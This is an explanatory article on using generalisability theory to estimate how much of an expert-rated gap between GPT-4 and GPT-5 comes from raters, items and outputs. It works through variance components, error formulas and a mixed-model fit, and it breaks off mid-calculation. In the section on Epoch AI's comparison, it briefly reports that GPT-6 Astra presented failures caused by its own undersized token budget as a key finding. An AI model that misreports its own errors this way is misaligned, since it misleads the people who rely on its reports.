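# Generalisability theory for expert ratings of AI outputs: how much of a GPT-4 to GPT-5 gap comes from the raters

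## What an expert-rated gap is and where its error comes from

Generalisability theory is a branch of measurement statistics used to estimate how much a score depends on the circumstances in which it was obtained, such as who did the marking, which questions came up and what day it was. Researchers developed it for school tests and psychological ratings, but the same problem arises when experts mark the work of AI models.

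In a typical study, researchers give the same tasks to OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 and ask experts in the field to score the answers from 1 to 5. The gap is GPT-5's mean rating minus GPT-4's. GPT-5 gets the higher mean, but a different set of experts might have found a different gap, or none.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023) and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Both are now old. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-5 to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 line. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026). On 17 November, Riley (2026) reported the release of the next pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

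OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work", and the obvious way to check that is to have professionals read the outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported a result of this kind. On more than 1,000 prompts, outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, a variant that spends more computation on each answer, to "GPT-5 thinking" 67.8% of the time. The experts chose between two answers instead of scoring them from 1 to 5, but the same sceptical question applies to both methods and to each new release. Would other experts have chosen the same way, on other prompts, with a fresh batch of answers?

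### A small table of ratings

An item is one task, prompt or clinical case that researchers give to the models. An output is one text that a model generates for an item, and repeating the item usually gives a somewhat different output. A rater is a person who scores outputs, though some studies use a language model instead. In the table below, which contains invented scores, three raters score one output from each model on each of two items.

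| Rater | Item 1, GPT-4 | Item 1, GPT-5 | Item 2, GPT-4 | Item 2, GPT-5 | Mean, GPT-4 | Mean, GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

Rater B is severe and scores every output one point lower than A does. Severity alone does not change the gap here, because it lowers both models' means equally and cancels when we subtract one from the other.

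Rater C changes the gap without seeming harsh or lenient. C's average over all four outputs is 4.0, the same as A's, but C puts the models two points apart, while A and B put them one point apart. Replacing C with another rater like A would reduce the gap from 1.33 to 1.0.

An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another. C's scores produce a model-by-rater interaction, meaning that raters differ in how much they favour one model over the other. The table also has a model-by-item interaction, since the gap is 2.33 on item 1 and only 0.33 on item 2. The choice of items matters more in this table than the choice of raters. Each model answered each item only once, so it is unclear from the table whether GPT-5's high marks on item 1 reflect a real strength on that task or one lucky output.

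Severity cancelled because every rater scored every item from both models, which makes this a crossed design. In a nested design, each rater sees only one model or only some of the items. If A had scored only GPT-4's outputs and B only GPT-5's, both means would be 3.5 and the gap would be zero. If they had swapped, A's mean for GPT-5 would be 4.5 and B's mean for GPT-4 would be 2.5, a gap of 2.0. The outputs and the raters' opinions of them are the same in both cases, so the gap changes only because of who rated which model.

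### What counts as error depends on the claim

Raters, items and outputs are all facets, or sources of variation in the measurement. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, as when three raters represent the many experts the researchers could have asked. A facet is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the study. For example, a hospital that will only ever need ten standard letters can treat those ten items as fixed. These choices define the universe of generalisation, which is the set of raters, items and outputs for which a result is supposed to hold.

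The investigator has to choose the universe, because no formula determines it. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) gives the example of an investigator, Smith, who wants to measure writing ability and accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters. Smith's results may be of little use to an investigator who is interested in high school teachers' ratings. Similarly, a study in which senior specialists rated medical answers may be of little use for predicting how the general practitioners who have to use those answers would rate them.

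The choice also affects the reliability figure. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives an example in which Smith plans to use three essay prompts and two raters. The generalisability coefficient, a relative of the ordinary reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.74 if prompts and raters are both random. It rises to 0.88 if Smith treats the prompts as fixed, because the claim then covers only those three prompts. The essays and the marking are no better. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which facets were held fixed.

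### One error term or several

In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, or X = T + E. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares this with the newer theory's equation, X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, which has a separate term for each source of error. In the classical equation, E includes B's severity, C's liking for GPT-5 and the luck of a single output, so an analyst who knows only the size of E cannot tell whether to hire more experts or write more tasks.

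The psychologist Lee Cronbach developed the alternative with Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser. According to Brennan's 2003 paper, the essentials were largely complete in technical reports from 1960 and 1961, which built on the work of earlier statisticians such as Ronald Fisher. The first journal article appeared in 1963. Most researchers nonetheless date the theory from the book that the three published with Harinder Nanda in 1972 (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*). Brennan's book *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the later extended treatment.

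Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the main idea from the 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues. A score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose", since the person who uses it would have accepted another tester, another set of questions or another day just as readily. That person would ideally want the average over all the acceptable versions, which Cronbach and colleagues called the universe score. Reliability is then how well one can generalise from the observed score to the universe score.

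Generalisability theory uses two kinds of study. In a G (generalisability) study, researchers collect ratings and estimate variance components, each of which is the part of the variance in ratings that comes from one facet or combination of facets. In a D (decision) study, they use those components to predict the error of a design that nobody has run yet.

Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* gives a real example. Students in California did five practical science tasks, one of which was to find out why the fish in a lake were dying, and three raters scored every student on every task from 0 to 4. The seven variance components add up to 1.036. Differences between students account for 0.298 of this, differences in rater severity for 0.003, and the student-by-rater interaction for none. By far the largest component, at 0.493, is the student-by-task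 interaction, meaning that students who did well on one task often did badly on another.

Recruiting more raters would have been a poor use of money for improving that test. In Brennan's D study, the generalisability coefficient is 0.73 with five tasks and three raters, and 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater. The second design gives a more dependable score with ten ratings per student instead of fifteen.

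Brennan attributes the small rater components to clear scoring rules and good training, so raters may matter more where these are missing. He cites studies from 1912 and 1913 in which school essays and geometry answers received a wide range of grades. Experts who score a free-form answer from 1 to 5, with little guidance on what a 3 means, may be more like those early graders than like the Californian raters.

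Error can also enter before the raters see anything. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers separately questioned each of twenty disaster survivors and two raters then scored the interviews. For anxiety, the survivor-by-rater variance component was 0.27, while the survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82, about as large as the variance between the survivors themselves (1.84). The raters ranked the survivors in much the same way, but the interviewers had drawn different answers from the same people. Outputs can introduce a similar error into a comparison of models. Two raters can agree entirely about a text, but the model might have written a much better or worse one on another try.

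### From many students to two models

In education, the measured objects are many students, and the usual aim is to tell them apart. Brennan notes in the 2003 paper that the objects need not be persons, but that analysts almost always treat them as random, meaning as a sample from some population. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, uses the same setup, with models in place of students and with items and raters as the facets. Its opening example is a ranking of ten models that changes when a colleague reruns the evaluation.

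Generalisability theory fits a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 less closely than it fits student assessment. The two models are not a sample from a larger population, and the reader wants to know about exactly these two. An estimate of the variance between models would rest on a single difference, so it makes more sense to treat the models as fixed and estimate the gap itself. The error terms still carry over fairly well, with the student-by-rater interaction becoming the model-by-rater interaction and the student-by-task interaction becoming the model-by-item interaction. The reliability coefficients, including the intraclass correlations that rating studies often report, carry over less well.

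The names GPT-4 and GPT-5 each cover more than one model. In the GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI told developers that "gpt-4" would point to newer versions over time, and that they could keep using the original by requesting "gpt-4-0314". GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models, with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Researchers who typed their items into ChatGPT to test GPT-5 therefore rated the whole system, including the router.

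### Three readings of the question

Taken literally, the question "How much of the gap is rater variance?" can't be answered with a percentage, because the gap is in points on the rating scale and a variance is in squared points. But people who ask it usually have one of three sensible questions in mind.

Someone who asks how much of the gap comes from the raters may want the raters' share of its error variance. If the study were repeated many times, each time with new raters, new items and new outputs, the gap would vary a little, and the variance of those results is its error variance. The raters' share is the part of that variance due to changing the raters, divided by the whole. This is the figure to use when deciding what to spend money on.

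Or they may want to know how large the rater error is relative to the gap, which is what matters for believing the result. Raters can account for most of the error variance even when their error is small relative to the gap, and vice versa. Suppose a study finds a gap of 1.0 with an error variance of 0.010, of which raters contribute 0.009, or 90%. The typical error from the choice of raters is the square root of 0.009, or about 0.09. That is less than a tenth of the gap, so other experts would almost certainly have preferred the new model too. Now suppose a study finds a gap of 0.2 with an error variance of 0.10, of which raters contribute 0.02, or 20%. The typical rater error is then 0.14, or 70% of the gap, so a new panel could easily find no gap, even with the same items and outputs.

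Finally, researchers may suspect that all the raters are wrong in the same way, which error variance does not measure. Suppose every expert on the panel likes long answers and gives GPT-5 an extra half point because its answers are longer. The raters then agree about the gap, so rater disagreement adds nothing to its error variance, but the gap is half a point too wide. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent, and taking more of them will not remove the error. To find this kind of error, researchers need something to compare the ratings with, such as answers already known to be right.

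## Deciding what the gap should hold for and writing its error formula

Suppose five specialists score GPT-4's and GPT-5's answers to twenty questions, and GPT-5's mean is 0.6 points higher. Saying that these raters scored these GPT-5 answers higher on average requires no statistical inference, because it only describes what happened. But most readers want to know whether similar experts would prefer GPT-5 on similar tasks. That claim covers experts and tasks outside the study, so it can be false even if every number in the study is right.

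The first step is to write the claim in enough detail that someone could dispute what it covers. For example, the claim might be that practising cardiologists give GPT-5's answers higher ratings than GPT-4's on questions that patients ask after a heart attack. Readers can then ask whether nurses count, or whether questions about diet do. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets such a boundary for a study in which language models score requests written by learners of English. Different wordings of the scoring instruction belong to the universe of generalisation if they convey the same criteria, but a wording that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Similarly, patients who rate an answer for reassurance are not extra raters in a study where cardiologists rate it for accuracy.

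A high agreement figure may cover a much narrower universe of conditions than the claim it supports. In Kishore's simulated data, the same model with the same instruction gave very consistent scores across five runs, with a median agreement coefficient of 0.93. Once other acceptable instructions and other models counted as sources of error, the generalisability coefficient for a single score was 0.74. Another model would have ordered the responses differently, which repeated runs of the first model could not show. Similarly, a specialist who marks the same answers twice and gives the same scores does not show that other specialists would agree.

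### Why the models are fixed and the rest usually random

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are fixed because the claim is about those two models, and replacing GPT-5 with another model would change the question. If one cardiologist replaced another, the question would be the same, though the answer might change. Whether a replacement changes the question is a fairly good test of whether a facet is fixed or random.

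Raters usually count as random, since readers care about the opinions of people outside the panel. Items usually do too. In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, the makers of a coding benchmark with 200 problems could have picked a different 200, which would have shifted the ranking of the models a little. Outputs are also random in most studies, because the next person to ask the question will get a new text.

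However, a company whose own three editors approve everything it publishes can treat those editors as fixed. A publisher choosing between two finished sets of texts can treat the outputs as fixed, but it then has to treat the items as fixed too, because each output belongs to one item and a new item always needs a new output.

### The parts of a single rating

The error formula starts from an equation for one rating:

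rating = grand mean + model + item + rater + model-by-item + model-by-rater + item-by-rater + output + residual

The grand mean is the average over everything in the universe. The model effect is how much better than average the model is, the item effect is how easy the item is, and the rater effect is how lenient the rater is. The model-by-item effect is a model's particular strength or weakness on one item, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a model that has memorised a specific question. The model-by-rater effect is a rater's liking for one model's style, and the item-by-rater effect is a rater's tendency to mark one item harshly, whichever model answered it. The output effect is the chance variation from one try to the next. The residual is whatever is left, such as a misread line or a rater's reaction to one particular text.

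In the table below, which uses invented numbers, one rater scores one answer from each model to the same question.

| Part of the rating | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Model | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Item | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Rater | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Item-by-rater | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model-by-item | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model-by-rater | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
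| Output | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Residual | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rating | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The question is hard and the rater is severe, but neither affects the difference. The true gap in this example is 0.8, but the rater sees a difference of 1.0 because the four effects at the bottom of the table happen to add up to 0.2. Nobody observes these effects separately in a real study, but an analyst can estimate how much each kind varies, as the next section explains.

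### From one rating to the variance of the gap

For a crossed design, let nᵢ be the number of items, nₒ the number of outputs each model generates per item, and nᵣ the number of raters.

The grand mean is in both models' averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Item difficulty and rater severity also cancel, because both averages contain the same items and the same raters. A hard item, for example, lowers both averages equally. The item-by-rater effects cancel too, since a cardiologist who marks the diet question harshly does so for both models. The difference between the two model effects is the true gap, which the study aims to estimate.

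The other four effects make up the error. GPT-5's average contains one model-by-item effect for each item, and the variance of an average of nᵢ independent effects is the variance of one effect divided by nᵢ. Extra raters don't reduce this part, because they would read answers to the same questions. Each model generates nᵢ × nₒ outputs, so the output variance is divided by that number. The model-by-rater variance is divided by nᵣ, the number of raters, and the residual variance is divided by the total number of ratings per model.

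GPT-4's average has the same four kinds of error. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so if the variances are equal for the two models, everything doubles:

error variance of the gap = 2 × [model-by-item / nᵢ + output / (nᵢ nₒ) + model-by-rater / nᵣ + residual / (nᵢ nₒ nᵣ)]

Each name in the brackets stands for a variance component. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the gap measured in one study and the true gap.

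To put numbers in, suppose the components for the twenty-question study are 0.20 for model-by-item, 0.10 for output, 0.04 for model-by-rater and 0.40 for the residual. These are invented too. With twenty items, one output per item and five raters, the terms are:

- model-by-item: 0.20 / 20 = 0.010
- output: 0.10 / 20 = 0.005
- model-by-rater: 0.04 / 5 = 0.008
- residual: 0.40 / 100 = 0.004

The error terms add up to 0.027. Doubling that gives the gap's error variance, 0.054, so the standard error is 0.23 points and the gap of 0.6 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. A new panel reading the same texts would bring new model-by-rater effects and new residuals, so the raters' share of the error variance is (0.008 + 0.004) / 0.027, or 44%.

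The residual is by far the largest component but adds the least error, because it averages out over a hundred ratings per model. The model-by-rater component is the smallest, but it averages over only five raters. Even with unlimited questions, these five raters would leave an error variance of 2 × 0.008 = 0.016, a standard error of 0.13.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that leaving out such a term can make confidence intervals too narrow. The raters in the paper are language models, called judges, and the usual interval reflects only variation between items or repeated runs. Adding items narrows the interval but does not reduce the error from the choice of judge and prompt, so the interval misses the true value more often. In a test where judges rated political texts for ideology, 95% intervals contained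 the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals that included the missing sources of error contained it 93% of the time.

However, some disagreement between raters doesn't affect a gap between models. In Messing's safety test, three judges classified 141 items, and the item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the total variance. Each item was a prompt together with one model's response to it. Some of the 44% may therefore come from judges who disagree about a prompt whichever model answers it, and that part would cancel in a gap. The rest comes from disagreement about particular responses and would not cancel. A total for rater disagreement has to be split into these two parts before it can be used in the formula.

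### What the factor of 2 assumes

Doubling one model's output variance is a simplification that assumes both models' outputs vary equally from one try to the next. If GPT-5's outputs vary less than GPT-4's, the analyst should add the two models' variances instead. For instance, variances of 0.04 and 0.16 add up to 0.20. Doubling their average of 0.10 gives the same total, but doubling just one of them gives 0.08 or 0.32.

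A question that is hard for GPT-4 is usually hard for GPT-5, so the two models' results on an item are far from independent. The equation puts the shared part into the item effect, which cancels in the gap. The model-by-item effect contains only what is particular to each model, and the formula treats these remainders as independent.

Some analysts define the leftovers so that they add up to zero across the models. With two models, if an item's leftover is d for GPT-5, it is −d for GPT-4. The difference is 2d, and its variance is four times the variance of d instead of twice. Both conventions give the same error in the gap, provided the analyst takes the variance component and the multiplier from the same one. A simpler check is to calculate the gap on each item and measure how much the gaps vary, which needs no multiplier.

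Items may not be independent either. Ten questions about the same drug are hardly ten separate tests of a model's medical knowledge, so dividing by ten underestimates the error.

The formula also has no separate term for a three-way interaction, in which a rater favours one model only on a particular item. If each model generates one output per item, the residual includes this interaction and the formula is still correct. With several outputs per item, the same preference can recur in all of them, so generating more outputs doesn't average it away. The interaction then needs its own term, 2 × model-by-item-by-rater / (nᵢ nᵣ).

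### What changes when a facet is fixed

If the claim covers only the twenty questions in the study, the model-by-item term drops out of the error, and the interaction becomes part of the gap being measured. GPT-5's special strength on question 7, for example, counts towards the gap because every repeat of the study would include question 7. The table shows the invented study under four different claims.

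| What the claim covers | Terms that count as error | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other experts, other tasks, fresh outputs | All four | 0.054 | 0.23 |
| These experts, other tasks, fresh outputs | Model-by-item, output, residual | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| Other experts, these tasks, fresh outputs | Output, model-by-rater, residual | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| Other experts, these tasks, these outputs | Model-by-rater, residual | 0.024 | 0.15 |

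The measured gap is 0.6 in every row. It is nearly four standard errors from zero under the narrowest claim and 2.6 under the broadest, so the conclusion holds under all of them. A gap of 0.4 would pass the usual threshold of about two standard errors in the last three rows but not in the first. A researcher who chose the claim after seeing that result could pick one that passed, which is a good reason to write the claim down beforehand. Kishore asks researchers to state in their reports whether they mean the raters they used or raters in general.

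### A separate panel for each model

If one panel scores GPT-4 and another scores GPT-5, rater severity no longer cancels out of the gap, so the formula gains a term of 2 × severity / nᵣ, where nᵣ is now the number of raters per panel.

Suppose the severity variance is 0.30, so raters typically differ from the average rater by a little over half a point. With five raters per panel, the extra variance is 2 × 0.30 / 5 = 0.12, which gives a standard error of √0.12 ≈ 0.35 points from severity alone. If the two models were equally good and there were no other errors, the panels would still score them more than 0.35 points apart about a third of the time.

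In the invented study, the error variance would rise from 0.054 to 0.174 and the standard error from 0.23 to 0.42, so the gap of 0.6 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The item-by-rater effects no longer cancel either, but they average out over a hundred ratings per model and usually add little. Adding items does not reduce the variance from severity, because a harsh panel is harsh on all of them. Assigning raters to the panels at random is worth doing because it stops anyone from giving the new model the more lenient panel, but it does not reduce this variance either.

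Few researchers would set up a study this way on purpose. It happens more often when somebody subtracts GPT-4's mean in a 2023 paper from GPT-5's mean in a 2025 paper. Kishore's three simulated raters, all language models, gave the same responses average scores ranging from 2.41 to 2.97 on a scale from 0 to 5. If the harshest rater had scored an old model and the most lenient a new one, the new model would have scored 0.56 points higher even if its responses were no better.

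How much this matters depends on the raters' training. In Brennan's Californian science test, the severity variance was 0.003. Two panels of five such raters would add 2 × 0.003 / 5 = 0.0012 to the variance, or a standard error of 0.03 points, which is small enough to ignore.

A panel that doesn't have time to read everything can divide the questions, rather than the models, among its raters. If one rater scores both models' answers to questions 1 to 10 and another scores both models' answers to 11 to 20, each rater's severity still affects both models' means equally. Raters should avoid marking all of GPT-4's answers before any of GPT-5's, because people can become harsher or more lenient as they go along, and that drift would end up in the gap.

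The cancellation also applies only to comparisons. Kishore distinguishes relative error, which affects how the rated objects compare with each other, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all the scores up or down. The claim that GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 is relative, but the claim that GPT-5's answers average at least 4, and are therefore good enough to send to patients, is absolute, so the panel's severity affects it even in a fully crossed design.

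### Are the tasks really a sample?

Researchers who accept that raters are random often treat tasks as fixed without saying so. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the same habit in language research in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Experimenters would compare, say, nouns with verbs by showing a few dozen words to a group of people, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their significance tests allowed for the chance that other people would have responded differently, but not that other words would have given a different result. Clark's remedy was to treat both people and words as random.

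In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the case again for social psychology, where the materials may be photographs of faces instead of words. They showed that ignoring the variation between stimuli leads to too many false positives, and that adding participants can make the problem worse.

Suppose an analyst of the invented study leaves out the model-by-item term but claims a result for tasks in general. The analyst then uses a standard error of 0.18 when the correct one is 0.23, and would find a "significant" gap between two equally good models about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Adding raters makes this worse because it reduces only the error that the analyst counts. With fifty raters instead of five, the analyst's standard error is 0.11, the correct one is 0.18, and the false-positive rate rises to about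 23%.

The experiments Clark discussed compared nouns with verbs, so they had to use different words in the two conditions, and differences in word difficulty remained in the result. GPT-4 and GPT-5 can answer the same questions, which removes item difficulty and leaves only the interaction between model and item. The fallacy is therefore less serious in model comparisons, though it can still occur.

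A serious objection is that researchers choose tasks because they are important, typical or easy to score, rather than drawing them at random from a list of everything cardiologists do. It therefore isn't obvious what it means to ask how the gap would vary over repeated samples of tasks. But raters aren't drawn at random either. They are mostly whoever agreed to take part, and people rarely conclude from this that the panel is the whole profession.

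If another team followed the same instructions for choosing tasks, it would come up with different questions. The random model-by-item term estimates how much that team's gap would differ as a result. The estimate may be too large if the researchers took care to cover every part of the field, because the other team's questions would then have much the same mix. The term does not measure bias in the instructions themselves. If both teams collect questions that GPT-4 is known to get wrong, both will find a large gap, partly because they picked questions on which GPT-4 had been unlucky.

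The objection is right that a standard error can't make a chosen set of tasks representative, but that doesn't mean the tasks are fixed. An analyst who treats them as fixed can't generalise to other tasks, and few papers limit their conclusions in that way. It seems better to treat the tasks as random and explain how the researchers chose them.

### Epoch AI's 17-point gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a comparison in November 2026 that raises most of these questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, in which people graded the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell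 and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score on the index as 174, a record at the time.

The two results don't have to conflict, because they are about different universes of items. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Two models could score equally on those tasks and still differ widely at designing a chart or planning an experiment. But a 17-point gap could also be partly luck, and how much of it is luck depends heavily on the number of tasks.

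An earlier run in October used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research on data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted every task once without human help. A model's score was the share of grading criteria its work met, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%.

Suppose a run with 11 tasks finds a gap of 17 points, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The standard error is 25 divided by the square root of 11, or 7.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 34. If tasks in the same area always gave the same gap, there would be only five independent results, one for each area. The standard error would then be 11 points and the interval −14 to 48. A gap that was similar on every task would be much more convincing. With a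 standard deviation of 10 points and 11 independent tasks, the interval would be 10 to 24.

With only one attempt per task, a bad try can look like a lack of ability. In the October run, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, the limit on how much text the tested models could produce. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra may make this mistake regularly, in which case it belongs in the model-by-item effect, or it may have made it only once. Finding out which would require repeated attempts at the same task.

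Epoch didn't choose the tasks at random, and the set changes with the results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do at Epoch, but it may bias a comparison between models, since removing a task that one company's model has mastered also removes any lead the model had on it.

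Epoch can reasonably treat some of these facets as fixed, because it wants to know whether it can hand its own work to a model, and the people who decide what it accepts are not a sample from a larger group. An outside firm that wants to know which model is better at research would have to treat both the graders and the tasks as random, so the same 17-point gap would be weaker evidence for that firm.

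Severity also affects Epoch's two main results differently. If the same people graded both models, a strict grader would lower both scores, and the 17-point gap would stay about the same. But Hong also reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That is an absolute claim, so a more lenient grader might have judged that some of the work met the standard.

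## Estimating the variance components from a table of ratings

The twenty-question study used invented variance components, but a researcher with real ratings has to estimate them. The easiest first step is to subtract each rater's score for GPT-4's answer to an item from the same rater's score for GPT-5's answer. In the example below, which is also invented, three raters scored both models' answers to four items, and each cell holds one of these differences.

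| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The gap is the mean of the twelve differences, 0.75 points. Rater C favours GPT-5 by 1.5 points on average, while B favours neither model. GPT-5 has its largest lead on item 3 and no lead on item 4.

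With only two models, the 95% confidence interval for the between-model variance would run from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times the estimate. Subtracting one model's rating from the other's for each item and rater avoids this problem, because the gap is then an average, and the analyst only has to estimate how much it would change with other items and raters. The subtraction cancels item difficulty, rater severity and item-by-rater effects. It also removes the factor of 2 from the error formula, since each difference already contains both models' errors.

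Psychologists and radiologists have the same problem when they compare two fixed conditions. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the example of people who categorise a set of faces twice, once with each face altered to look more typically White and once more typically Black. The people correspond to raters, the faces to items and the two alterations to the two models. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software for planning radiology studies in which several readers compare two imaging methods.

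### The components by hand

The calculation uses three mean squares, which measure how much the differences vary between items, between raters, and for neither reason.

The four item means differ from the overall mean of 0.75 by 0.25, −0.42, 0.92 and −0.75. The squares of these differences add up to 1.639. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of items, gives the variance of the item means, 0.546. Multiplying that by 3, the number of raters behind each mean, gives a mean square for items of 1.639.

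The rater means differ from the overall mean by 0, −0.75 and 0.75, and the squares of these differences add up to 1.125. Dividing by 2 and multiplying by 4, the number of items averaged in each mean, gives 2.25.

The residual is the part of each difference that the item and rater means don't predict. The mean for item 2 is 0.33, and B averages 0.75 below the mean of all three raters, so we would expect B's difference on item 2 to be −0.42. It is actually 0, which leaves a residual of 0.42. The squares of all twelve residuals add up to 0.833, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a mean square of 0.139.

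The item means would differ a little even if GPT-5's lead were the same on every item, because each mean contains three residuals. The item mean square is therefore expected to equal the residual variance plus three times the item component. For raters, it is the residual variance plus four times the rater component. Solving for the components gives:

- items: (1.639 − 0.139) / 3 = 0.50
- raters: (2.25 − 0.139) / 4 = 0.528
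- residual: 0.139

Stanford AIMS Lab calls this the method of moments and says it takes little computation but is crude, because it uses only a few summaries of the data. It is enough for a complete table like this one.

The variance of the gap follows from dividing each component by the number of things it averages over:

0.50 / 4 + 0.528 / 3 + 0.139 / 12 = 0.125 + 0.176 + 0.012 = 0.3125

The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.56 points, so the gap of 0.75 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

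### Other standard errors from the same table

An analyst who ignored the raters and items could treat the table as twelve independent differences. The variance of these differences is 0.932, and dividing by 12 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.28. The gap would then be 2.7 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.36, and the analyst would probably report it as significant.

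But the differences aren't independent, because all four of C's differences include C's preference for GPT-5. The analyst could not have learned from a fifth item whether other raters share that preference.

| Treatment of the table | Variance of the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent differences | 0.078 | 0.28 |
| Items random, raters fixed | 0.137 | 0.37 |
| Raters random, items and outputs fixed | 0.188 | 0.43 |
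| Items and raters both random | 0.3125 | 0.56 |

Two of these come from familiar tests. A paired t-test on the four item means, averaged over raters, gives a standard error of 0.37, and a t-test on the three rater means gives 0.43. Either is fine for the narrower claim it supports. The figure of 0.28 doesn't match any of the claims. If the claim is only that these raters would find the same gap on marking these outputs again, the error comes from just the residual, and the standard error is 0.11.

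The standard error is also an estimate, and an imprecise one with only three raters and four items. Judd and colleagues allow for this with the Satterthwaite approximation, which estimates the effective degrees of freedom for a combination of variances. This table has about four, so the 95% interval is the gap plus or minus about 2.75 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, or from −0.8 to 2.3. These ratings are compatible with a large improvement or with GPT-5 being worse than GPT-4.

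### Why the raters account for 60% or 33%

The raters' error variance is the sum of the rater and residual parts, 0.176 and 0.012, or 0.1875 before rounding. That is 60% of the total of 0.3125 and 33% of the squared gap of 0.5625.

The answers differ because the first is relative to the total error variance and the second to the squared gap. Suppose every difference in the table were 0.75 higher. The gap would double to 1.5, and the raters would disagree as much as before. They would still account for 60% of the error variance, but that variance would be only 8% of the squared gap.

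Adding items instead raises the raters' share. With eight items rather than four and the same components, the item error would halve, and the raters' share would rise to 74% because the other sources of error would contribute less. The raters' error variance would hardly change, going from 33% to 32% of the squared gap. A researcher who saw only the share might think that the raters had become less reliable.

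The 33% makes the error from the choice of raters look smaller than it is, because it compares squared values. On the rating scale, the typical error from the choice of raters is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.43 points, which is 58% of the gap.

### Fitting a mixed model

Real tables have missing ratings and sometimes several outputs per item, so most analysts now fit a mixed model instead of calculating mean squares. A mixed model combines fixed and random effects. Here, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a fixed effect, and the differences between raters and between items are random effects.

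The data file has one row per rating, with columns for the score, the rater, the item and the model. The analyst codes the model as a number, c, which is 0.5 for GPT-5 and −0.5 for GPT-4. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the command is:

```
lmer(score ~ c + (c | rater) + (c | item) + (1 | rater:item),
     data = ratings, REML = TRUE)
```

The coefficient of c is the gap. The term (c | rater) gives each rater an intercept, which is that rater's severity, and a slope, which is how much more or less than average the rater favours GPT-5. The term (c | item) gives each item a difficulty and its own departure from the average gap. The last term covers a rater who marks one item harshly whichever model answered it. Judd and colleagues use the same terms when every participant responds to every target once in each condition.

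For the example table, the variance of the rater slopes would be 0.528 and that of the item slopes 0.50. The residual variance would be 0.069, half the figure from the table of differences, because it now describes one rating instead of a difference between two. The gap's variance is then

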